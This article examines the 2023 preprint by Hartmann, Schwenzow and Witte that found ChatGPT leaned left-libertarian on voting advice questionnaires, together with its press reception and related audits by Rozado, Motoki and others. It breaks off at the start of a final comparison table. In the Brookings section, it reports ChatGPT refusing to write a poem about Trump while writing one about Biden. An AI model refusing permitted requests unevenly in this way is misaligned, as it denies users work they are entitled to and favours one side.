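# Reception of Jochen Hartmann's ChatGPT political ideology paper in media and research

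## What the 2023 preprint did and found

*The political ideology of conversational AI* (2023), by Jochen Hartmann, Jasper Schwenzow and Maximilian Witte, is a research paper on the politics of ChatGPT, which OpenAI released on 30 November 2022. The researchers gave the chatbot political questionnaires, including two that voters use to find a party that suits them. They concluded that it had a "pro-environmental, left-libertarian" orientation, meaning that it leaned left on economic questions and favoured personal freedom on social ones, and that it was closest to the Greens in both Germany and the Netherlands. They posted the paper publicly as a preprint, without waiting for a journal to review it. The study is an early example of an audit, in which outsiders give an AI system set inputs and record its answers.

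Some readers have since treated the result as early evidence of a real political lean, while others hold that forced answers to a questionnaire do not show how a chatbot behaves with its users. Which reading is more convincing depends largely on how the experiments worked. The paper's appendix includes enough of the raw answers for anyone to redo the scoring by hand.

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte posted the preprint on 5 January 2023, five weeks after ChatGPT's release. They came from business schools, not political science. Hartmann joined the Technical University of Munich (TUM) that month and is its professor of digital marketing, according to TUM's *Prof. Dr. Jochen Hartmann*. Schwenzow and Witte worked at the University of Hamburg, where Witte was a doctoral candidate at the marketing chair, according to the university's *Maximilian Witte, M.Sc*.

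### Three questionnaires

Two of the three experiments used voting advice applications, websites that compare a user's answers on policy statements with the parties' official positions and rank the parties by agreement. Hartmann and colleagues used the 2021 general election editions of Germany's leading application, the Wahl-O-Mat, and its Dutch counterpart, the StemWijzer. The Wahl-O-Mat has 38 statements, and users answer "agree", "neutral" or "disagree" to each, according to Heinrich Heine University. The StemWijzer has 30 statements and began in 1989 as a printed booklet with a scoring table, according to *About the StemWijzer* by ProDemos, the civic education institute that makes it.

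The third experiment used the Political Compass Test, an online questionnaire of 62 statements that is not specific to any country. It places respondents on two axes, economic (left to right) and social (libertarian to authoritarian). According to the Political Compass, the social axis is needed because people often describe social attitudes in left-right terms that suit only economics. This test offers four answers, from "strongly agree" to "strongly disagree", with no neutral option.

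All three experiments used a forced-choice prompt, which told ChatGPT that it could answer only with one of the listed options and then gave the statement. ChatGPT often did not follow this instruction. Its replies to the German and Dutch statements averaged 81 words, mostly justification, and the paper gives no rule for reducing such a reply to a single code.

The authors preregistered the experiments. *Practical routes to preregistration* defines this as documenting a research plan before the study begins, in a timestamped record that nobody can alter unnoticed. Readers can then tell what the researchers decided before they saw the data. This offers some protection against running many tests in search of a striking result, but it doesn't show whether a questionnaire is a good instrument for studying a chatbot.

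Hartmann and colleagues also ran the German questionnaire and the Political Compass Test five more times each, to see whether the result held when the prompts changed. One rerun repeated the original prompts exactly. Another put the statements in reverse order, and a third added "please respond" and "thank you". The fourth negated each statement, so that a consistent respondent would have to give the opposite answer, and the fifth used prompts translated into Spanish. In the abstract, they claim that the result is robust across English, German, Dutch and Spanish, but the appendix describes a translation check only for Spanish.

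The paper's headline figure of 630 political statements includes these reruns. The German questionnaire has 38 statements, each run six times (228 prompts), the Dutch one has 30, each run once, and the Political Compass Test has 62, each run six times (372). The 630 prompts use 130 different statements.

### What ChatGPT answered

On the Wahl-O-Mat, ChatGPT agreed with 20 statements, disagreed with 5 and stayed neutral on 13. It favoured higher taxes on air traffic, tighter limits on rent increases and an earlier exit from coal power. But it differed from the Greens on some statements. It rejected the general motorway speed limit that they supported, and it agreed that only the politically persecuted should receive asylum, which they opposed.

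The website used these answers to calculate an alignment score for each party, the percentage agreement between the respondent's answers and the party's. The paper calls Die Linke "Socialists", the FDP "Liberals", the CDU/CSU "Conservatives" and the AfD "Nationalists". The scores from all six German runs were as follows.

| Party | Main run | Exact repetition | Reverse order | Formality | Negation | Spanish translation |
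|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Greens | 72.4% | 65.8% | 71.1% | 78.9% | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| Socialists | 67.1% | 63.2% | 71.1% | 73.7% | 75.0% | 71.1% |
| Social Democrats | 64.5% | 57.9% | 60.5% | 65.8% | 64.5% | 65.8% |
| Liberals | 55.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 51.3% | 47.4% | 51.3% |
| Conservatives | 55.3% | 56.6% | 51.3% | 48.7% | 47.4% | 56.6% |
| Nationalists | 38.2% | 44.7% | 36.8% | 31.6% | 38.2% | 39.5% |

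In every run, the three left-leaning parties scored above the other three, and the Nationalists came last. The Greens always came first, but they tied with the Socialists in three of the five reruns (the paper's text reports only two).

In the Netherlands, the Greens' sister party, GroenLinks, came first with 47%, followed by the Socialists and Social Democrats with 40% each. The two websites score answers differently, so the drop from 72% to 47% does not mean that ChatGPT was less green in Dutch politics. The German Wahl-O-Mat gives partial credit when one side is neutral. The Dutch StemWijzer counts only exact matches, according to *Handreiking deelname stemwijzers* (2021), a guide by the Dutch party CDA for its local branches. ChatGPT was neutral on 11 of the 30 Dutch statements, where parties seldom are, so it lost most of those points. Under the German method, the same answers would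 give GroenLinks 38 of 60 points, or 63%.

The Dutch result is the weaker of the two. GroenLinks' 47% represents 14 matching answers out of 30. By a count from the appendix, the party that the authors label "right-wing populists" had 10 matches, only two fewer than the Socialists. Those matches include opposition to free child care and to the legal sale of soft drugs by coffee shops. The four-answer gap between that party and GroenLinks is weak evidence for a ranking because the 30 statements were run only once.

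ChatGPT landed in the left-libertarian quadrant of the Political Compass Test in all six runs. It agreed that possessing marijuana for personal use should not be a crime and disagreed that the rich pay too much tax. On the Wahl-O-Mat, it had been neutral on both the controlled sale of cannabis and a wealth tax. The statements differ, so the comparison is inexact, but the Political Compass Test has no neutral option, which probably made ChatGPT look more decided than on the other questionnaires.

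The "libertarian" half of the label depends heavily on this third test. In the main German run, ChatGPT agreed equally with the Liberals and the Conservatives. The authors also mapped the parties using principal component analysis, which reduces many variables to a few while keeping as much of the variation as possible. On the German map, ChatGPT sits between the Greens, the Socialists and the Liberals. On the Dutch map, it is further from the liberal parties, which the authors attribute to the stronger liberal tradition in Dutch politics.

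### How much rests on a single answer

The Wahl-O-Mat's scoring is simple enough to redo. The Bundeszentrale für politische Bildung, the federal agency behind the site, sets out the scoring grid in its *Rechenmodell* (2022). A party gets two points when its position matches the user's, one point when only one of them is neutral, and none when they are opposed. With 38 statements and no extra weighting, the maximum is 76 points.

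Scoring the answers in the paper's appendix with the grid gives the Greens 55 points and the Socialists 51, which correspond to the reported 72.4% and 67.1%. Half of that four-point lead comes from one statement, on whether the state should continue to collect church tax for religious communities. ChatGPT and the Greens agreed, while the Socialists disagreed. If ChatGPT had disagreed, both parties would have scored 53.

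An exact repetition of the prompt gave the Greens 65.8%, or 50 points, five fewer than in the main run. Some variation is normal because chatbots of this kind generate their replies partly by chance, but this difference is larger than the gap between first and second place. The claim that ChatGPT would have voted for the Greens in particular, rather than for some party on the left, therefore has little support.

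The far-right Nationalists, however, scored 29 points, 26 behind the Greens. Reversing one answer can close that gap by four points at most, so erasing it would take at least seven reversals, all in the same direction. The gap was narrowest in the exact repetition, where it was still 21 percentage points. In the paper's significance test, the number of agreements differed across the six parties by more than chance would easily explain (p = .011), but the test does not single out the Greens.

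### The comparison with voters

Hartmann and colleagues went on to compare ChatGPT with the German electorate, and reported that it was 13.7 percentage points more favourable to the Socialists than voters were, 4.3 points more favourable to the Greens and 3.1 points more favourable to the Liberals. To get there they had to turn alignment scores into something like vote shares. They divided each party's score by the sum of all six:

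share of party *i* = alignment score of party *i* ÷ sum of the six alignment scores

For the Socialists this is 67.1 ÷ 352.8, or 19.0%. The Federal Returning Officer's *2021 Bundestag Election* (2021) gives the party's actual vote share as 4.9%, which becomes 5.4% when the six parties' shares are scaled to add up to 100%. The difference is the reported 13.7 points.

This formula pulls every respondent towards an even split. Someone who agreed equally with all six parties would score 16.7% for each, and so would seem 11.3 points more favourable to the Socialists than voters were, only because the Socialists are a small party. The table shows the same calculation for all six parties, based on the paper's scores and the official result.

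| Party | ChatGPT's share | Voters' share (scaled) | ChatGPT minus voters | Indifferent respondent minus voters |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Socialists | 19.0% | 5.4% | +13.7 | +11.3 |
| Social Democrats | 18.3% | 28.1% | −9.9 | −11.5 |
| Greens | 20.5% | 16.2% | +4.3 | +0.5 |
| Liberals | 15.7% | 12.6% | +3.1 | +4.1 |
| Conservatives | 15.7% | 26.4% | −10.7 | −9.7 |
| Nationalists | 10.8% | 11.3% | −0.5 | +5.4 |

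The formula thus accounts for most of the Socialists' 13.7 points but less than half of the Greens' 4.3. The authors cite the Liberals' +3.1 as support for a left-libertarian orientation, but an indifferent respondent would score higher. ChatGPT agreed with the Nationalists least of all the parties, yet on this measure it looks about as favorable to them as the electorate was.

Most people agree with rival parties on many policies, so agreement with a party's policies is not the probability of voting for it. A better comparison would be German voters' own Wahl-O-Mat alignment scores, which the paper does not report. Its evidence that ChatGPT's answers lean left is much stronger than its evidence for the size of the gap between ChatGPT and the public.

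### Stated limits, possible causes and publication

The authors acknowledged that they had relied on two voting advice applications and called for tests in more countries and languages. They also wanted studies of real conversations in which people ask ChatGPT for political advice, but said that OpenAI's restrictions on its data were an obstacle. Critics later raised a similar objection. The paper went beyond questionnaires in only one example. When asked for a short poem about the climate, with no instruction to take a side, ChatGPT wrote about heat waves, wildfires and hurricanes and the need to act. The authors called the example anecdotal but took it as a sign that the "green ideology" extends beyond the test statements. However, a poem that mentions the effects of climate change is weak evidence of a party preference.

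The paper suggests several possible causes of ChatGPT's political lean. The lean could come from the web text that OpenAI collected to train the model, from the people who wrote example answers and ranked ChatGPT's outputs during training, or from the filters meant to stop harmful content. The experiments don't favour any one of these explanations, because they examined only the finished product. The authors also warn that attempts to remove bias can backfire.

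The preprint seems never to have been published in a journal. In March 2023 Hartmann and colleagues deposited their data and analyses at the University of Hamburg, under closed access, with a note that they had submitted the paper to the journal PNAS. That August Hartmann said in TUM's *Artificial intelligence has an opinion* (2023) that the project was "not yet finished". The publication list of Hartmann's chair, TUM's *Publikationen*, still listed it as a working paper in June 2026. Witte's page at the University of Hamburg, which includes a journal article from 2026, also lists it as a working paper, and neither list includes a journal version.

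## How the press and policy writers reported the paper

Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte's paper reached journalists and policy writers within months. Four early uses can be traced: a news article, a study for the German parliament, a think-tank commentary and an account by Hartmann's own university. The first three used the paper mainly to support their own points, and none of the four examined closely how the questionnaires worked.

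### A supporting reference

In early 2023 the AI news site The Decoder published *ChatGPT has left-wing bias*, which was mostly about David Rozado, a researcher who had given ChatGPT several political orientation tests in three rounds. In early December 2022 Rozado placed the chatbot among "Establishment Liberals". About two weeks later its answers had moved towards the centre on three of four tests, and Rozado suspected that OpenAI had adjusted it. After 9 January, 14 of 15 tests gave left-leaning results.

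The Decoder mentioned the preprint only in its closing lines, where it said that a study by German researchers backed up Rozado's findings and quoted one sentence from the abstract. It did not name the authors, give the party results or say that the paper was a preprint, and it quoted no independent researcher on either project. The claim of support was fair about the direction of ChatGPT's political lean. But The Decoder did not ask whether the answers reported in the preprint might also change from one version of ChatGPT to the next, even though Rozado's results had shifted within two weeks.

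The German parliament's advisers gave the finding even less attention. In February 2023 the Bundestag commissioned a study of ChatGPT from its Office of Technology Assessment (TAB). The parliament's research committee published the study on 21 April and invited experts to discuss it in public five days later, according to TAB's *Study on ChatGPT for the German Bundestag* (2023). The study, Albrecht's *ChatGPT und andere Computermodelle zur Sprachverarbeitung* (2023), cited the preprint in a section on journalism and public communication.

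Albrecht cited Hartmann's paper for part of one sentence in a list of open questions. Albrecht noted that ChatGPT answers users individually yet reaches millions, so it is unclear how media law should treat it. Albrecht asked whether general law was enough or whether such a system needed special regulation, given its possible influence on what people buy and how they form opinions. The citation, alongside one to Rozado's work, supports the point about opinions. The passage does not give the direction of ChatGPT's lean or mention the Greens.

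Hartmann and colleagues recorded only ChatGPT's answers. A consistent lean could influence users only if they asked political questions and were swayed by the answers, and the preprint has no data on either. Albrecht described the influence as "possible", so the citation is defensible, but it is not evidence that parliament's advisers had examined and accepted the finding.

### The Brookings test

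In *The politics of AI*, a commentary published in May by the Washington think tank Brookings, Baum and Villasenor (2023) cited the preprint more prominently, near the start. They correctly called it a preprint and quoted its main conclusion, but did not describe the questionnaires, the party scores or the robustness checks, and quoted no outside researcher on the paper. They also included an example from social media in which ChatGPT wrote a poem about President Biden but refused to write one about Donald Trump. They reproduced the refusal in mid-April, but when they tried again in early May, ChatGPT was willing to write about Trump.

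Baum and Villasenor then ran their own test. They told ChatGPT to consider only facts and to answer "Support" or "Not support", depending on whether facts supported the statement. Like Hartmann's, this prompt forced a choice, but it had no neutral option. They gave each statement in two opposite forms, each in a new chat, to see whether the answers were consistent. They entered every statement three times and got the same answer each time. They also compared the free ChatGPT, which ran on GPT-3.5, with the paid version, which ran on the newer GPT-4. Both gave the same answers except where the table names a model.

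| Statement | Answer | Answer to the opposite statement |
|---|---|---|
| Undocumented immigrants benefit American society | Support | Not support |
| Abortion access should be a woman's right | Support | Not support |
| Single-payer health care would benefit society | Support | Not support |
| A ban on selling semi-automatic weapons would benefit society | Support | Not support |
| Higher taxes on high earners would benefit society | Support | Not support |
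| Using the SAT in college admissions is racially discriminatory (GPT-3.5) | Support | Not support |
| Using the SAT in college admissions is racially discriminatory (GPT-4) | Not support | Not support |
| A universal basic income would be good policy | Not support | Not support |
| The US should intervene abroad to promote democracy | Not support | Not support |
| "Stand your ground" gun laws benefit society | Not support | Not support |

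On the first five statements, ChatGPT took the usual position of the American left and rejected its opposite. On the last three, it rejected both sides. For example, it rejected both the claim that a universal basic income would be good policy and the claim that it would be bad policy. Baum and Villasenor warned that someone who entered only one statement from such a pair could wrongly conclude that ChatGPT held a coherent view.

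ChatGPT's rejection of both statements in some pairs may be less contradictory than it looks. The prompt asked whether facts supported each statement, and a person could reasonably hold that facts alone do not settle whether a universal basic income is good policy. But whether abortion should be a right is not a purely factual question either, so by that standard ChatGPT's answer on it is harder to explain. ChatGPT seems to have withheld judgement on some contested questions and not others, and where it took a side in these examples, it was usually the left's. A habit of answering "Not support" would not produce this pattern, since each of the five left-leaning pairs includes a "Support".

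Baum and Villasenor presented these pairs as examples and did not draw them from a fixed list, so the pairs cannot show how often ChatGPT leaned left. The Wahl-O-Mat is better suited to this, because other people had chosen its 38 statements for a German election before ChatGPT existed. Hartmann and colleagues had already negated all 38 statements in one of their reruns, and the left-leaning parties stayed ahead. The commentary does not mention this rerun, although it bears directly on the warning about one-sided questions. The rerun doesn't fully resolve that concern, because a party's total score doesn't show whether ChatGPT contradicted itself on individual statements.

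Baum and Villasenor still concluded that ChatGPT clearly leaned left. They thought the training data might be one cause, but suspected that the people who rated its answers during training mattered more. They wanted companies to be open about how they choose those people. They opposed government regulation of political bias in chatbots and argued that the US First Amendment's protection of free speech rules it out. Albrecht had cited the same preprint a few weeks earlier while asking whether Germany needed special rules.

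### The university's account

TUM published its own account on 10 August 2023, seven months after the preprint. The university reported that national and international media had featured the findings "extensively", and listed the *Boston Globe*, the business magazine *WirtschaftsWoche* and the broadcaster Bayerischer Rundfunk, but gave no titles or dates for the items. It also said that a background paper for the Bundestag had cited the work. Albrecht's study, number 26 in TAB's series of background papers, fits that description.

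TUM described ChatGPT as most likely to vote for the Greens, "closely followed" by the Social Democrats and then the Left. In the preprint, however, the Left (the paper's "Socialists") scored above the Social Democrats in all six German runs. The mistake does not change the general direction of the result, but it makes ChatGPT look closer to the centre-left than it was.

Unlike the other items, the account includes comment from Hartmann. He wondered whether developers would build models that offer several perspectives on controversial issues, or whether chatbots would come to differ in their politics, "similar to news platforms". He called making the models safe and unbiased "a nontrivial problem". TUM presented the effect of conversations with ChatGPT on users' behaviour as an open question.

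According to TUM, more competition would let users choose models they trust and would reduce the risk that one of those models is politically biased. The second claim does not follow, because competition gives users an alternative to a biased chatbot, but Hartmann's comparison with news platforms suggests that the rivals might have leanings of their own. TUM's article quoted nobody from outside the project, which is unsurprising because it was promoting the work of the university's own professor.

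### A study with a journal behind it

A week later a different paper on the same subject drew much more attention. Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) compared ChatGPT's ordinary answers with those it gave when impersonating supporters of particular parties and politicians. They reported a bias towards the Democrats in the United States, Labour in Britain and President Lula in Brazil. The journal *Public Choice* received their manuscript in March and published it on 17 August.

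The University of East Anglia, where Motoki worked, issued a press release the same day. The university acknowledged earlier concerns about bias but named no earlier study, and it called Motoki's work "the first largescale study using a consistent, evidenced-based analysis". Whether that is fair depends on how size is measured. Motoki and colleagues asked each of the 62 Political Compass questions 100 times, which produced 6,200 ordinary answers, compared with Hartmann's 630. But Hartmann and colleagues had used 130 different statements, including the same 62, in preregistered experiments more than seven months earlier. The news agency Inter Press Service repeated the "first largescale study" wording almost unchanged in *Artificial Intelligence Faces Charges of Left-Wing Political Bias* (2023).

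The paper also had outside comment, which the preprint had lacked. Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to study measuring political bias in ChatGPT*, from a British organisation that gathers scientists' comments for journalists, contains three quite different responses:

- Stuart Armstrong of the AI company Aligned AI thought that the study revealed "relatively little" about political bias. Many politicised questions have correct answers, so a chatbot could side with one party because it was accurate, or because it was inaccurate. Armstrong also wanted tests of ordinary users' questions.
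- Nello Cristianini, an AI professor at the University of Bath, found the approach interesting but pointed out that the Political Compass Test is "not a validated research tool".
- Duc Pham, an engineering professor at the University of Birmingham, accepted the result and thought that it reflected possible bias in the training data.

Armstrong's and Cristianini's objections also apply to parts of the preprint. Hartmann and colleagues had not checked the accuracy of ChatGPT's answers, and one of their three experiments used the Political Compass Test. Cristianini called for more rigorous instruments. The two voting advice applications partly meet this request because they compare answers with parties' official positions, but they were made for voters rather than for measuring chatbots.

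At least nine news outlets covered the Motoki paper. *The Washington Post* ran Gerrit De Vynck's story under the headline "ChatGPT leans liberal, research shows", according to ArnoldIT's *Accidental Bias or a Finger on the Scale?* (2023). In Mail Online's *ChatGPT DOES have a left-wing bias, study finds*, Chadwick (2023) presented the study as confirmation of what users had long suspected. Some coverage was second-hand. Gizmodo's *WokeGPT* took the main finding from *The Washington Post*, and Blaze Media's *ChatGPT shows 'significant and systematic political bias' toward the left* relied on the *New York Post*. BGR's *I'm Not Surprised ChatGPT Shows 'Robust Evidence' Of Liberal Bias* contrasted the paper with ChatGPT's denial that it had political beliefs.

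The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor criticized this coverage in their newsletter. They wrote in AI Snake Oil's *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?* that the media had reported the paper "unquestioningly", and that neither the *Post* nor *Forbes* had quoted an independent researcher on it. The first charge is a little harsh on the *Post*, judging by what appears to be a copy of its story, onlinezmeendotpk's *ChatGPT has a liberal bias, research on AI’s political responses shows* (2023), which notes long-standing criticism of the Political Compass Test. The second charge stands, because although De Vynck interviewed two outside researchers, Chan Park and Soroush Vosoughi, the story quotes them on their own research and not on Motoki's methods.

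Narayanan and Kapoor's main complaints about the study itself were that it tested an older model than the one in ChatGPT and forced that model to choose from fixed answers. The programmer Willison (2023), in *Does ChatGPT have a liberal bias?*, called their post "an excellent debunking". In *Study reveals left-wing bias in ChatGPT's responses*, midian182 of the technology site TechSpot had reported the finding without outside comment. The site added a correction on 20 August, and the headline now ends with "Correction: it doesn't".

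TechSpot's correction went too far. Narayanan and Kapoor had written that ChatGPT might well express liberal views to users, but that this paper was poor evidence for it. TechSpot repeated their finding that GPT-4 refused to give an opinion on 84% of the questions, but left out the 53% refusal rate of GPT-3.5, the model in the free version that most people used. Within days, TechSpot had published two opposite headlines, both overconfident.

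Hartmann's paper does not appear in the East Anglia press release, the Science Media Centre's comments, the copy of the *Post*'s story, Gizmodo's or TechSpot's articles, or Narayanan and Kapoor's critique. The East Anglia study probably got more attention largely because it was published in a journal and had a press release. Its subject may have helped too, since a finding about Democrats and Labour would interest American and British readers more than one about the German Greens.

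### Later tests by journalists and policy writers

By 2024 some journalists were running such tests themselves. Brussels Signal's *German State elections experiment suggests AI has leftist bias* (2024) reported that data journalists at the Swiss newspaper *Neue Zürcher Zeitung* had ChatGPT answer the Wahl-O-Mat before that September's state elections in Thuringia and Saxony. It also reported that chatbots opposed deportations and would vote for socialist parties if they could.

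In a 2026 policy brief on chatbots and politics, the Berlin economic research institute DIW cited a newer study by Buket Kurtulus and Anna Kruspe that used the 38 Wahl-O-Mat statements for the 2025 German federal election. Kurtulus and Kruspe compared ChatGPT with its rivals Grok and DeepSeek, while Hartmann and colleagues had tested only ChatGPT.

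## Other tests of ChatGPT from 2022 and 2023

The best evidence that Hartmann, Schwenzow and Witte's finding was real is that other researchers found much the same. David Rozado, Motoki and colleagues, a master's student in Leiden and a team in Dortmund all gave political questionnaires to ChatGPT or a closely related model. They used different questionnaires, covering the politics of several countries, and all reported a lean to the left.

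### Rozado's tests and the question of priority

Rozado posted the first results on Substack on 5 December 2022, five days after ChatGPT's release and a month before the preprint, and UnHerd (2022) reported them two days later. He had used four questionnaires: the Political Compass Test, the Political Spectrum Quiz, the World's Smallest Political Quiz and a Pew Research Center quiz that sorts Americans into political types. All four classified ChatGPT's answers as left-leaning. Marginal Revolution's *What are the politics of ChatGPT?* (2022) published a list drawn from the Political Compass answers, in which ChatGPT opposed the death penalty, was sceptical of free markets and supported benefits even for people who refuse to work.

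Rozado therefore reported the general finding first, including the Political Compass result. Hartmann and colleagues added a comparison with real political parties, a preregistered plan and reruns with altered prompts.

Rozado ran a second round of tests later in December. In the newsletter that The Decoder quoted, he counted three tests whose results had moved towards the centre, but in the journal *Social Sciences* in March 2023 he counted two and called the shift mild.

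The journal article mainly covered the January round, in which 14 of the 15 tests gave left-leaning results and the other, the Nolan Test, classified the answers as centrist. Rozado often added "please choose one of the following" to get ChatGPT to take a position. The January version still refused to answer some questions in the Pew quiz, so he used the 15 December version's answers for that quiz.

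The agreement between 14 of the 15 tests is weaker evidence than it seems, because the tests overlap. Six came from one website, IDRlabs, and one of those was the Spanish edition of another. Political quizzes also tend to ask about the same few subjects, such as abortion, taxes and the death penalty, so a chatbot that answers consistently on those will get similar results from most of them. Rozado himself warned that such tests may not measure political orientation reliably.

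### Leiden and Dortmund

Merel van den Broek, a linguistics student, had heard that ChatGPT leaned left in English and wanted to know whether it did so in Dutch. According to Leiden University's *ChatGPT has left-wing bias in Stemwijzer voting advice application*, van den Broek had it fill in the 2021 StemWijzer for a course assignment. Its answers most closely matched the positions of the Socialist Party (SP), Denk and the liberal D66, and least matched those of the right-wing parties JA21, BBB and FVD. Stephan Raaijmakers, who taught the course, called the test "only a small experiment" but thought the bias was clear.

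Hartmann and colleagues had used the same edition of the StemWijzer, and ChatGPT's top party in their test was GroenLinks, which is not among van den Broek's first three. Although both tests placed ChatGPT on the left, their disagreement about the party fits the small margins in the preprint's own scores and is another reason to doubt that ChatGPT favoured the Greens in particular.

In Dortmund, Jérôme Rutinowski and colleagues gave ChatGPT the Political Compass Test repeatedly, and its answers placed it in the left-libertarian quadrant every time. They also made 70 runs of questionnaires from the website iSideWith on the politics of the G7 countries, and those results leaned progressive too. TU Dortmund University's *ChatGPT Shows Tendencies Towards Progressive Political Views* reports that the team also gave ChatGPT personality tests, on which it scored 76.3% for openness (the human average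 is 73.1%) and 82.55% for agreeableness (the human average is 75.4%). Rutinowski saw these scores as consistent with the political results because people with these traits tend to hold progressive views.

ChatGPT's personality and political test results may be consistent simply because OpenAI built it to be a friendly and helpful assistant, which will give agreeable answers to a personality test whatever its politics. A similar study, *Is GPT-4 Less Politically Biased than GPT-3.5?* (2024), found that both versions scored as left-libertarian on the Political Compass Test.

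### Motoki's impersonation method

A Political Compass score depends on where the test's makers put the centre. In *More human than human*, Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rodrigues (2023) tried to avoid this problem by having ChatGPT supply its own points of comparison.

Their prompt contained dozens of statements and asked for one row per statement. Each row had to give the model's own choice, then the choice of an average Democrat, then that of an average Republican. The researchers coded the answers from 0 (strongly disagree) to 3 (strongly agree). They repeated this 100 times with the statements in random order, and averaged the answers by bootstrapping, which means drawing many new samples from the answers already collected. For each persona they then fitted a line through the 62 averages:

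model's own answer to statement *i* = β₀ + β₁ × persona's answer to statement *i* + error

The model tends to agree where the persona agrees if β₁ is positive, and to disagree there if it is negative. The standardised β₁ is the correlation between the two sets of answers, which runs from −1 to 1.

| Persona | β₀ | β₁ | Correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average Democrat | 0.123 | 0.838 | 0.957 |
| Radical Democrat | 0.478 | 0.601 | 0.935 |
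| Average Republican | 1.679 | −0.193 (not significant) | −0.118 |
| Radical Republican | 2.793 | −0.916 | −0.859 |

The model's own answers were almost the same as those it gave for a Democrat, and had little relation to those it gave for a Republican. In Brazil the correlation with a supporter of Lula was 0.97, and in Britain the correlation with a Labour supporter was 0.98. (Motoki and colleagues interpret β₀ as the average disagreement between model and persona. It is really the answer that the line predicts where the persona strongly disagrees.)

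They added three checks. One was a dose-response test using radical personas. If the model's answers reflected the meaning of the labels, a stronger label should change them. The answers did change, most visibly for the Republicans.

The placebo test used statements that ChatGPT had written to be politically neutral. The model's own answers correlated strongly with those of both personas, which suggests that the word "Republican" does not lower the correlation by itself. But the test was easy to pass because many of the statements were truisms, such as that people prefer a comfortable bed to a hard floor. A few were not obviously neutral, including one on diverse and inclusive communities.

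In the third check, the model answered as a member of various professions. Its answers as an economist, professor or government employee resembled its answers as a Democrat, as American data would predict. So did its answers as a soldier, although the American military leans Republican, and its answers as a businessman were only slightly closer to its Republican ones. Motoki and colleagues took this as further evidence of a Democratic bias. It could equally mean that the model is poor at impersonation, and their whole method depends on the model impersonating people well.

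The averages for single statements also give grounds for doubt. On the statement that the rich are too highly taxed, the Democrat scored 1.50 and the Republican 1.06, so the model's Democrat was more sympathetic to rich taxpayers than its Republican was. The Brazilian personas had the same problem, with 1.27 for the Lula supporter and 0.55 for the Bolsonaro supporter. In comments collected by the Science Media Centre, Stuart Armstrong had warned that if ChatGPT is bad at playing a persona, it will look biased in this comparison even when it isn't.

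### The criticism of Motoki's study

The older model that Narayanan and Kapoor complained about in AI Snake Oil was OpenAI's text-davinci-003. Motoki and colleagues had justified using it because it belonged to the GPT-3.5 series, on which OpenAI said ChatGPT was based. The University of East Anglia told the press that they had used "version 3.5 of ChatGPT". The difference between text-davinci-003 and ChatGPT matters because OpenAI had said in February 2023 that it trained ChatGPT to withhold opinions on controversial questions.

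When Narayanan and Kapoor gave the models 62 statements without a list of options, GPT-4 refused to answer 84% of them and GPT-3.5 refused 53%. GPT-4 answered only 5 directly, and GPT-3.5 answered 24. When the researchers made the models pick from a list, both answered directly about 80% of the time, and Motoki's more restrictive prompt had never produced a refusal. The format therefore largely determined whether ChatGPT took a position. The refusal rates don't measure which side it took when it did answer.

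The most damaging objection came from Colin Fraser, whose findings Narayanan and Kapoor added to their post. Fraser found that ChatGPT showed the reported agreement with Democrats only when the prompt named Democrats before Republicans. With the order reversed, it agreed more often with Republicans. According to Fraser's posts, quoted in Birchtree's *Figuring out how to report on the fundamental chaos of LLMs*, ChatGPT sided with the party named first 81% of the time.

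A likely reason is the layout of the rows. A language model writes from left to right, and each word it produces depends on the text before it. In Motoki's prompt the Democrat's answer always came straight after the model's own, so the model may have repeated its own answer. Shuffling the statements 100 times could not correct for this, because the order of the parties never changed. Fraser's test still weakens the complaint about the model, because ChatGPT reproduced the original result when the prompt was the same.

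The order effect casts more doubt on the comparison with the personas than on the model's own answers. On average, those answers were against the death penalty (0.77 on a scale from 0 to 3) and a ban on abortion (0.63), and in favor of legal marijuana possession (1.89). But they tended to agree that people who refuse work should not expect society's support (1.84) and that freer markets make freer people (1.62). In Rozado's December test, ChatGPT's answers had been on the opposite side on those last two subjects.

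### The authors' response

Motoki and colleagues do not seem to have answered Narayanan and Kapoor directly. VOI's *Academics Dispute Opinions Regarding Research Papers That Claim ChatGPT Has Left Political* relays comments that the co-author Victor Rangel (Rodrigues in the 2023 paper) made to the news site Cointelegraph. Rangel said that the extra tests dealt with alternative explanations and acknowledged that some critics thought the method was leading or the results were random. The authors also said that their paper was not the "last word". These comments do not address the choice of model or the order of the parties.

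A later study by Motoki, Pinho Neto and Rangel (2025), *Assessing political bias and value misalignment in generative artificial intelligence*, comes closest to a reply. They switched to GPT-4, gave each persona its own prompt, and compared the answers with those of real Americans in a Pew Research Center survey. They also collected 200 rounds, because the first study had not shown that the averages stabilize.

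GPT-4 answered 19 of the survey's questions as an "average American". Against the answers of left-wing Americans, the slope (β₁) was 0.752 for GPT-4's average American and 0.447 for the real one, and the researchers concluded that GPT-4's version was too far left. But the correlations, calculated from the paper's figures, are about 0.73 for GPT-4 and 0.80 for real Americans, so the public was closer to the left by the measure that the 2023 study emphasised. In addition, the test measures how well GPT-4 can describe the average American rather than what it tells users by default.

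Motoki and colleagues then had GPT-4 write short essays from a general, a left-wing and a right-wing perspective. The general essays were closer to the left-wing ones on 13 themes, closer to the right-wing ones on four, including American military supremacy, and tied on two. This addresses the complaint about multiple choice, but GPT-4 wrote all three sets, so the researchers were again comparing the model with itself.

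In *Unveiling Biases in AI* (2025), ChatGPT first placed itself on a left-right scale and then answered 16 questions. The researchers compared its answers with those of people in the European Social Survey. ChatGPT's answers were further left than the position it had given itself, especially on the environment, civil rights and inequality.

### Which objections apply to the preprint

The objection to forced choice applies to all three of Hartmann's experiments, although the voting advice applications allowed "neutral" as an answer. Narayanan and Kapoor's refusal rates are harder to apply to his results, because they date from August 2023 and OpenAI had changed ChatGPT since January.

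The other main objections do not apply. Hartmann and colleagues typed their prompts into the ChatGPT interface, as Röttger and colleagues record in an appendix to *Political Compass or Spinning Arrow?* (2024), so they tested the product that people were using. They gave one statement per prompt and mentioned no parties, so party order could not distort the answers. For the German and Dutch questionnaires, the parties themselves supplied their positions, so the result didn't depend on how ChatGPT would portray a Green or a Conservative. In these respects, the unpublished preprint was better designed than the journal article that received more attention.

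### How independent the tests are

| Audit | Model | Instrument | Repetitions | Comparison group | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Rozado, December 2022 | ChatGPT | Four political tests | Two rounds | None | Left-leaning, then nearer the centre |
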